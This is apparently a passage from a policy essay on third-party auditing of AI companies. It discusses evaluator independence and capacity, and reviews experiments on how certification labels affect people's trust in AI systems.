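The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed third-party assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as its example of too narrow a scope.

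METR's work does fairly well on the first point, because it examined what was happening inside the company before any product reached customers. The new arrangements do worse on the second. The Illinois law centres on catastrophic risks and METR studied the pace of research, so neither checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or treats some users unfairly. Brundage and colleagues would include such harms, but an auditor with limited time may well concentrate on the disasters that legislators mention.

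The third danger is greatest where a certificate reduces a company's liability, as it would have under the first version of SB 813. Redaction rights can also favor the company. Illinois's rules on access and publication could correct some of this, depending on how much the state lets developers withhold. The White House accord lets companies choose their own auditors, and because it is voluntary, a company that gives its auditor too little access breaks no law.

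### Whether there are enough auditors

METR spent about 27 person-weeks on one question at one company. Four studies of that size a year at each of the six companies in the accord, one for each kind of risk in the frontier auditing paper, would take about 660 person-weeks, or a year's work for roughly 14 people. A full audit of security and management would take more. Even so, the main constraint is probably finding people who understand how developers train the largest models and who do not depend on those developers, rather than the number of auditors needed.

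Many people with this knowledge work for the companies, used to work for them or could earn far more by joining them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others. But Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable even if it receives no money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small, which puts them at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate.

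Evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 on the minimum conditions for independent work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical blog post, finds several gaps in it:

- the check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers
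- an evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor to control it
- donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies
- no rule can remove the fear of losing access next time.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The standard could ban evaluators from discussing jobs with a company during an assessment and for a year afterwards, and require donors to declare their investments. The last gap would remain as long as developers decide which evaluators get access.

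Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations captured. METR's reports are some evidence against this, since METR criticised Anthropic's public wording and disclosed the extent of the redactions. This evidence is not conclusive, because a finding that a company's models are improving twice as fast is unlikely to hurt a company preparing to sell shares. A report that recommended delaying a profitable model would be stronger evidence.

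Developers may also count a lot of ordinary help as outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, lists providing extra expertise and staff during busy periods of testing as one of the functions of third-party assessors. This can make a model safer, but assessors in this role are helping the developer run its own tests, not checking its claims.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. No such body exists for AI. California's registry could become a modest version of one. But the state has until 2029 to set up the registry, while the accord's auditors are supposed to be in place by the end of this month.

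## Experiments on certification labels and trust

Few patients or job applicants will read an auditor's report. They are more likely to see a badge in a waiting room or a line on a website saying that an AI system is certified. Since 2023, several teams have tested how such labels affect people's opinions of AI. The labels usually raise stated trust, at least when people trust the issuer. There is much less evidence that labels help people tell good systems from bad ones.

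### A Swiss label, before and after

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested the Digital Trust Label from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. To get the label, a company requests an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A committee of auditing experts then checks the auditor's report. The label does not show users how accurate the system is.

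The researchers first interviewed 12 people who had heard of AI but did not work with it. They then surveyed 302 Swiss adults, chosen to match the population by age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. After reading about the label, they rated both systems again, this time as having earned it.

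| Average rating | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| High stakes, willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Low stakes, trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Low stakes, willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

The researchers called these effects small to medium, using a measure that compares each gain with how much the changes varied from person to person. Compared with how much people's original ratings varied, the gains are small, at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Even with the label, people trusted high-stakes AI less than low-stakes AI without it.

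When asked directly, 81 percent preferred AI with a label, and 71 percent said they would be more likely to accept a labelled system's decision. But only 55 percent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. One interviewee wanted to know whether the AI was right 99 percent of the time or only 80 percent. Others worried that a label with no accuracy figure could encourage "blind trust", that there would be too many labels to keep track of, or that companies would not keep the promises behind them. Some of the criteria also confused interviewees. Eleven of the 12 roughly understood what "security" covered, but only two did so for "fair user interaction".

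The survey's main weakness is that it had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing the label. Participants who had just read about an expert audit and were then asked the same question again could guess which answer the researchers expected. The Swiss Digital Initiative also paid 2,500 francs towards recruiting the sample, although it had no part in the design or analysis.

### Why results differ

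In the preregistered study *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally made no difference to how much participants trusted an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

One possible explanation is that before-and-after designs exaggerate a label's effect. If so, experiments that show the label to one group and not to another should find smaller effects. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, which found fairly large effects. Participants imagined using a fictional system, such as one called MyJob that chooses which applicants to interview, and rated it on a seven-point scale.

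The third experiment is the most informative, because it used 846 people chosen to resemble the UK population. The first two recruited through social media and direct messages, and their participants were mostly Germans with an average age of about 28. In the third, participants who saw a label rated the system's competence 5.06 on average, compared with 4.27 for those who did not, a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations and at least twice the size of the Swiss effects. Intention to use the system was 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it. Unlike the Swiss researchers, de Almeida and colleagues found no sign that the label mattered more when the stakes were high. In the Swiss survey, low-stakes uses started with higher ratings and so had less room to rise.

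The wording probably contributed to the large effects. Participants in the label group read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. The others read that the system "has not received a certification label", a notice that uncertified products don't carry in a real shop or hospital.

People's beliefs about the certifier therefore explain the conflicting results better than study design does, whether before-and-after or separate groups. The Swiss and UK participants both learned that independent experts stood behind the label, and Wischnewski and colleagues found an effect only among people who trusted the issuer. The explanation is tentative because nobody randomly assigned people to trust an institution, and those who trust institutions in general may also be quicker to trust a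 certified machine.

Labels may also harm products that lack them. In the UK experiment, people who also saw a labelled system rated an unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 among people who saw no labels. This penalty would be fair if the unlabelled product had failed an audit but unfair if it came from a small firm that could not afford one, and buyers usually cannot tell which is the case.

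### Whom people want as the certifier

Respondents to the Swiss survey answered an open question about who should award AI labels. Forty-nine percent named the government, 37 percent named a non-governmental organisation, and only 5 percent named a company. Several interviewees said that a certifier should have no financial ties to the firms it certifies.

In *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch compared possible certifiers in an online experiment covering four kinds of AI decision. Consumers approved most of government certifiers, then of non-profit ones, and least of for-profit ones. This ranking may not hold everywhere, since people in the US surveys preferred independent experts to a new federal agency.

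Most certificates now on sale do not fit these preferences well. AIUC is a start-up, private firms charge fees for ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and manufacturers pay Europe's notified bodies. A buyer who sees the CE mark might well assume a public authority has tested the product. Certifiers could avoid some of this confusion by printing on the label who did the assessment and who paid for it.

Public preference is also a poor guide to competence. Respondents who choose the government may be thinking of its impartiality and legal powers rather than whether its staff can test a neural network. France's regulator uncovered the PIP fraud, but state auditors found potential violations of New York City's hiring law, most of which the city's agency had missed.

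### Labels with grades

Graded labels can both raise trust in good products and warn people about poor ones, whereas pass-or-fail seals can raise trust but do little to warn. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that rated data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Trust rose with the grade, and so did the extra amount people would pay. People trusted unlabelled products about as much as those graded intermediate, so a low grade left them trusting a product less than if it had no label.

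In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) repeated the test with 100 people, more realistic advertisements and a single grade for overall trustworthiness, shown on a label like the coloured Nutri-Score on European food packets. Higher grades again increased trust, and also intention to use the product, but did not change people's opinion of the brand. Unlabelled products again did about as well as those with middling grades.

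This last result is a problem for voluntary schemes. In economic theory, if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, nearly all of them will. The best seller discloses to stand out, then the next best discloses to avoid being grouped with the worst, and so on down. This works only if buyers think badly of sellers who don't disclose. If buyers instead assume that an unlabelled product is average, makers of below-average products do better by leaving theirs unlabelled. Erlei and colleagues describe this pattern in food, where makers of healthier products volunteer nutritional information and makers of less healthy ones often don't. Compulsory labels do shift demand towards healthier food.

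A graded AI label would therefore warn people about poor products only if every seller had to display it. The grades would also need a sound basis. An overall score could hide a serious weakness, since a tool with excellent data protection and poor accuracy might be rated average. Pfeuffer's studies used imaginary products, so they show that people understand grades but not that anyone can assign them correctly.

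### Real seals and invented ones

Labels work only if people can tell real ones from fake ones. Amtivo's *Britain’s £5 Billion Trust Problem* (2026) reports a survey of 1,560 UK adults who saw ten genuine trust marks and three that the company had made up, including one for a "UK Plumbing Assessment Scheme". Thirty-two percent claimed to have seen at least one of the invented marks, and 17 percent said they knew what at least one meant. Amtivo is in the certification industry and benefits if people worry about fake marks.

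The headline figure also slightly exaggerates the danger. Many of these people said only that they had seen the mark and did not know what it meant, and it is easy to think one has seen a professional-looking logo before. For each fake mark, at most 1 percent said they had relied on it for an important decision, compared with 34 percent for Britain's food hygiene ratings, which are simple and familiar.

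People's limited knowledge of some genuine marks is more worrying for AI. Of those surveyed, 34 percent had seen the CE mark or its British equivalent but did not know what it meant. Very few of them probably know how to read the notified body's number beside the mark on a medical device. Scharowski and colleagues add that some manufacturers put the CE mark on products that do not meet EU standards.

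People do not often check whether certification marks are genuine. In Amtivo's survey, 55 percent had never done so and another 17 percent would not know how. A public register of certificates is still worth having, because a hospital's purchasing department or a journalist can use it. But it will not protect most consumers unless someone also prosecutes firms that display false marks.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

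Most of these experiments asked people for their opinions. Certifiers often cite such results as evidence for the much stronger claim that labels build justified trust.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What certification does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Ask people to rate a system | Usually raises it, if people trust the certifier |
| Willingness to use | Ask whether they would use it or pay more for it | Usually raises it |
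| Actual reliance | Record whether they follow the system's advice | Little evidence so far |
| Calibrated trust | Compare reliance on good systems with reliance on bad ones | Hardly tested |

A label that raises trust can improve, worsen or have no effect on people's ability to choose the more accurate system. Suppose people give two diagnostic tools a trust score of 50 each, although one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, and a label adds 10 points. If only the better tool has the label, people rightly trust it more. If both have it, trust rises but people are no better at telling the tools apart. If only the worse tool has it, as can happen when sellers of weak products seek out a label with lax standards, trust rises and people are more likely to choose the worse tool. The Swiss survey could not distinguish these cases because participants rated descriptions of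 systems, which had no accuracy to measure. Scharowski's dissertation nevertheless presents labels as a way to increase "warranted" trust.

Suppose people working alone are right 75 percent of the time, and a label persuades them to hand over 20 more of every 100 decisions to an AI tool. With the better tool they get three more decisions right, and with the worse one they get three more wrong. If half the labelled tools are bad, these gains and losses cancel out, so the label raises trust without improving decisions on average.

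*Earned, Not Manufactured* argues that trust in chatbots often comes from human-like cues and users' own biases, whether or not the product meets any standard. A well-designed seal could also win trust regardless of the system's quality, since people looking at it cannot see the audit that justifies the trust.

### When people use a certified system

*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the research by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, describes an online experiment that measured what 644 people did when they used AI to identify bacterial infestations. The systems varied in reliability, and only some participants had one that was presented as certified.

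Before using the AI, people rated their trust in certified systems about 11 percent higher than in uncertified ones and reported being about 5 percent less vigilant, which could be dangerous if the certificate is wrong. After they had used it, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either rating, and the system's reliability mattered most. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust. A certifier that approves unreliable systems may therefore damage trust in those systems, and perhaps in its own certificates too.

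Experience outweighed the label, which is encouraging, but this may depend on how quickly people discover mistakes. A missed tumour may go unnoticed for months, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that the software was wrong. In such cases a certificate could influence people for much longer. Experience also helps less when there are many products to choose from. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment chose among ten systems and learned only slightly from one round to the next.

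People with an unreliable system also followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. This alone doesn't show that their reliance was better calibrated, because someone who obeys the AI every time would follow all of its correct advice too. Researchers would also have to find that people with certified systems were just as good at rejecting wrong advice as people with uncertified ones.

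Even perfect information may not produce the right amount of reliance. In Erlei and colleagues' study, people were reluctant to delegate even to a system they knew was good, which cost them about 20 percent of what they could have earned. A label cannot fix this kind of caution, which may come from a dislike of risk or of giving up control.

### The experiment still missing

To test whether certification helps people trust the systems that deserve it, researchers need systems of known quality, a certificate related to that quality, and people doing real tasks. In the study of bacterial infestations, unreliable systems could also be certified, so it tested how people respond to a certificate but not how much they gain from one that reflects a system's quality.

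Suppose radiologists read chest X-rays with AI tools, some right 90 percent of the time and others 60 percent. Researchers randomly divide the radiologists into three groups. One group sees no certificates. Another sees certificates from a strict certifier that passes nearly all the good tools and few of the bad ones. The third sees identical-looking certificates from a lax certifier that passes almost everything. For each X-ray, the researchers record the radiologist's opinion before and after seeing the AI's answer, and compare both opinions with a CT scan from the same day.

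The main measure would be how much more often radiologists follow the good tools than the bad ones. If certification calibrates trust, this gap should be wider with the strict certifier than with no certificates. If radiologists rely as much on the lax certifier's tools as on the strict one's, they are responding to the seal and not to the quality of the check. Halfway through, the researchers could make a certified tool less accurate, as a faulty update might, to see whether the certificate makes radiologists slower to notice.

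To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 75 to 78 percent, using a two-sided 5 percent test, such a study would need about 3,100 decisions in each group. If each person made 30 decisions, that would take about 105 people per group, or perhaps 250 because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Recruiting 750 radiologists would be hard, but a version with members of the public would be little larger than existing experiments. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK each judge 15 cases with the help of an AI that classifies skin marks, with payment as an incentive. Their design separates what people expect of the AI from how it performs, and researchers could add a certificate to it.

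A version for patients would need different measures. About half of the Swiss participants chose medical diagnosis as their high-stakes use, but they were imagining the situation, and in practice the hospital usually chooses the software that reads an X-ray. Patients decide whether to accept a diagnosis, ask for a second opinion or agree to a biopsy. Researchers could tell them that a regulator, their own hospital or a medical association had approved the tool, then measure whether they questioned poor tools more often than good ones.

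The experiment should also test people and software together. In interviews that OwnYourAI summarises, experts said that certifiers of medical AI should assess how well the doctor and the system perform as a team. Even an accurate certificate for the software might make the team perform worse if the doctor looks less carefully because someone else has already checked the system.
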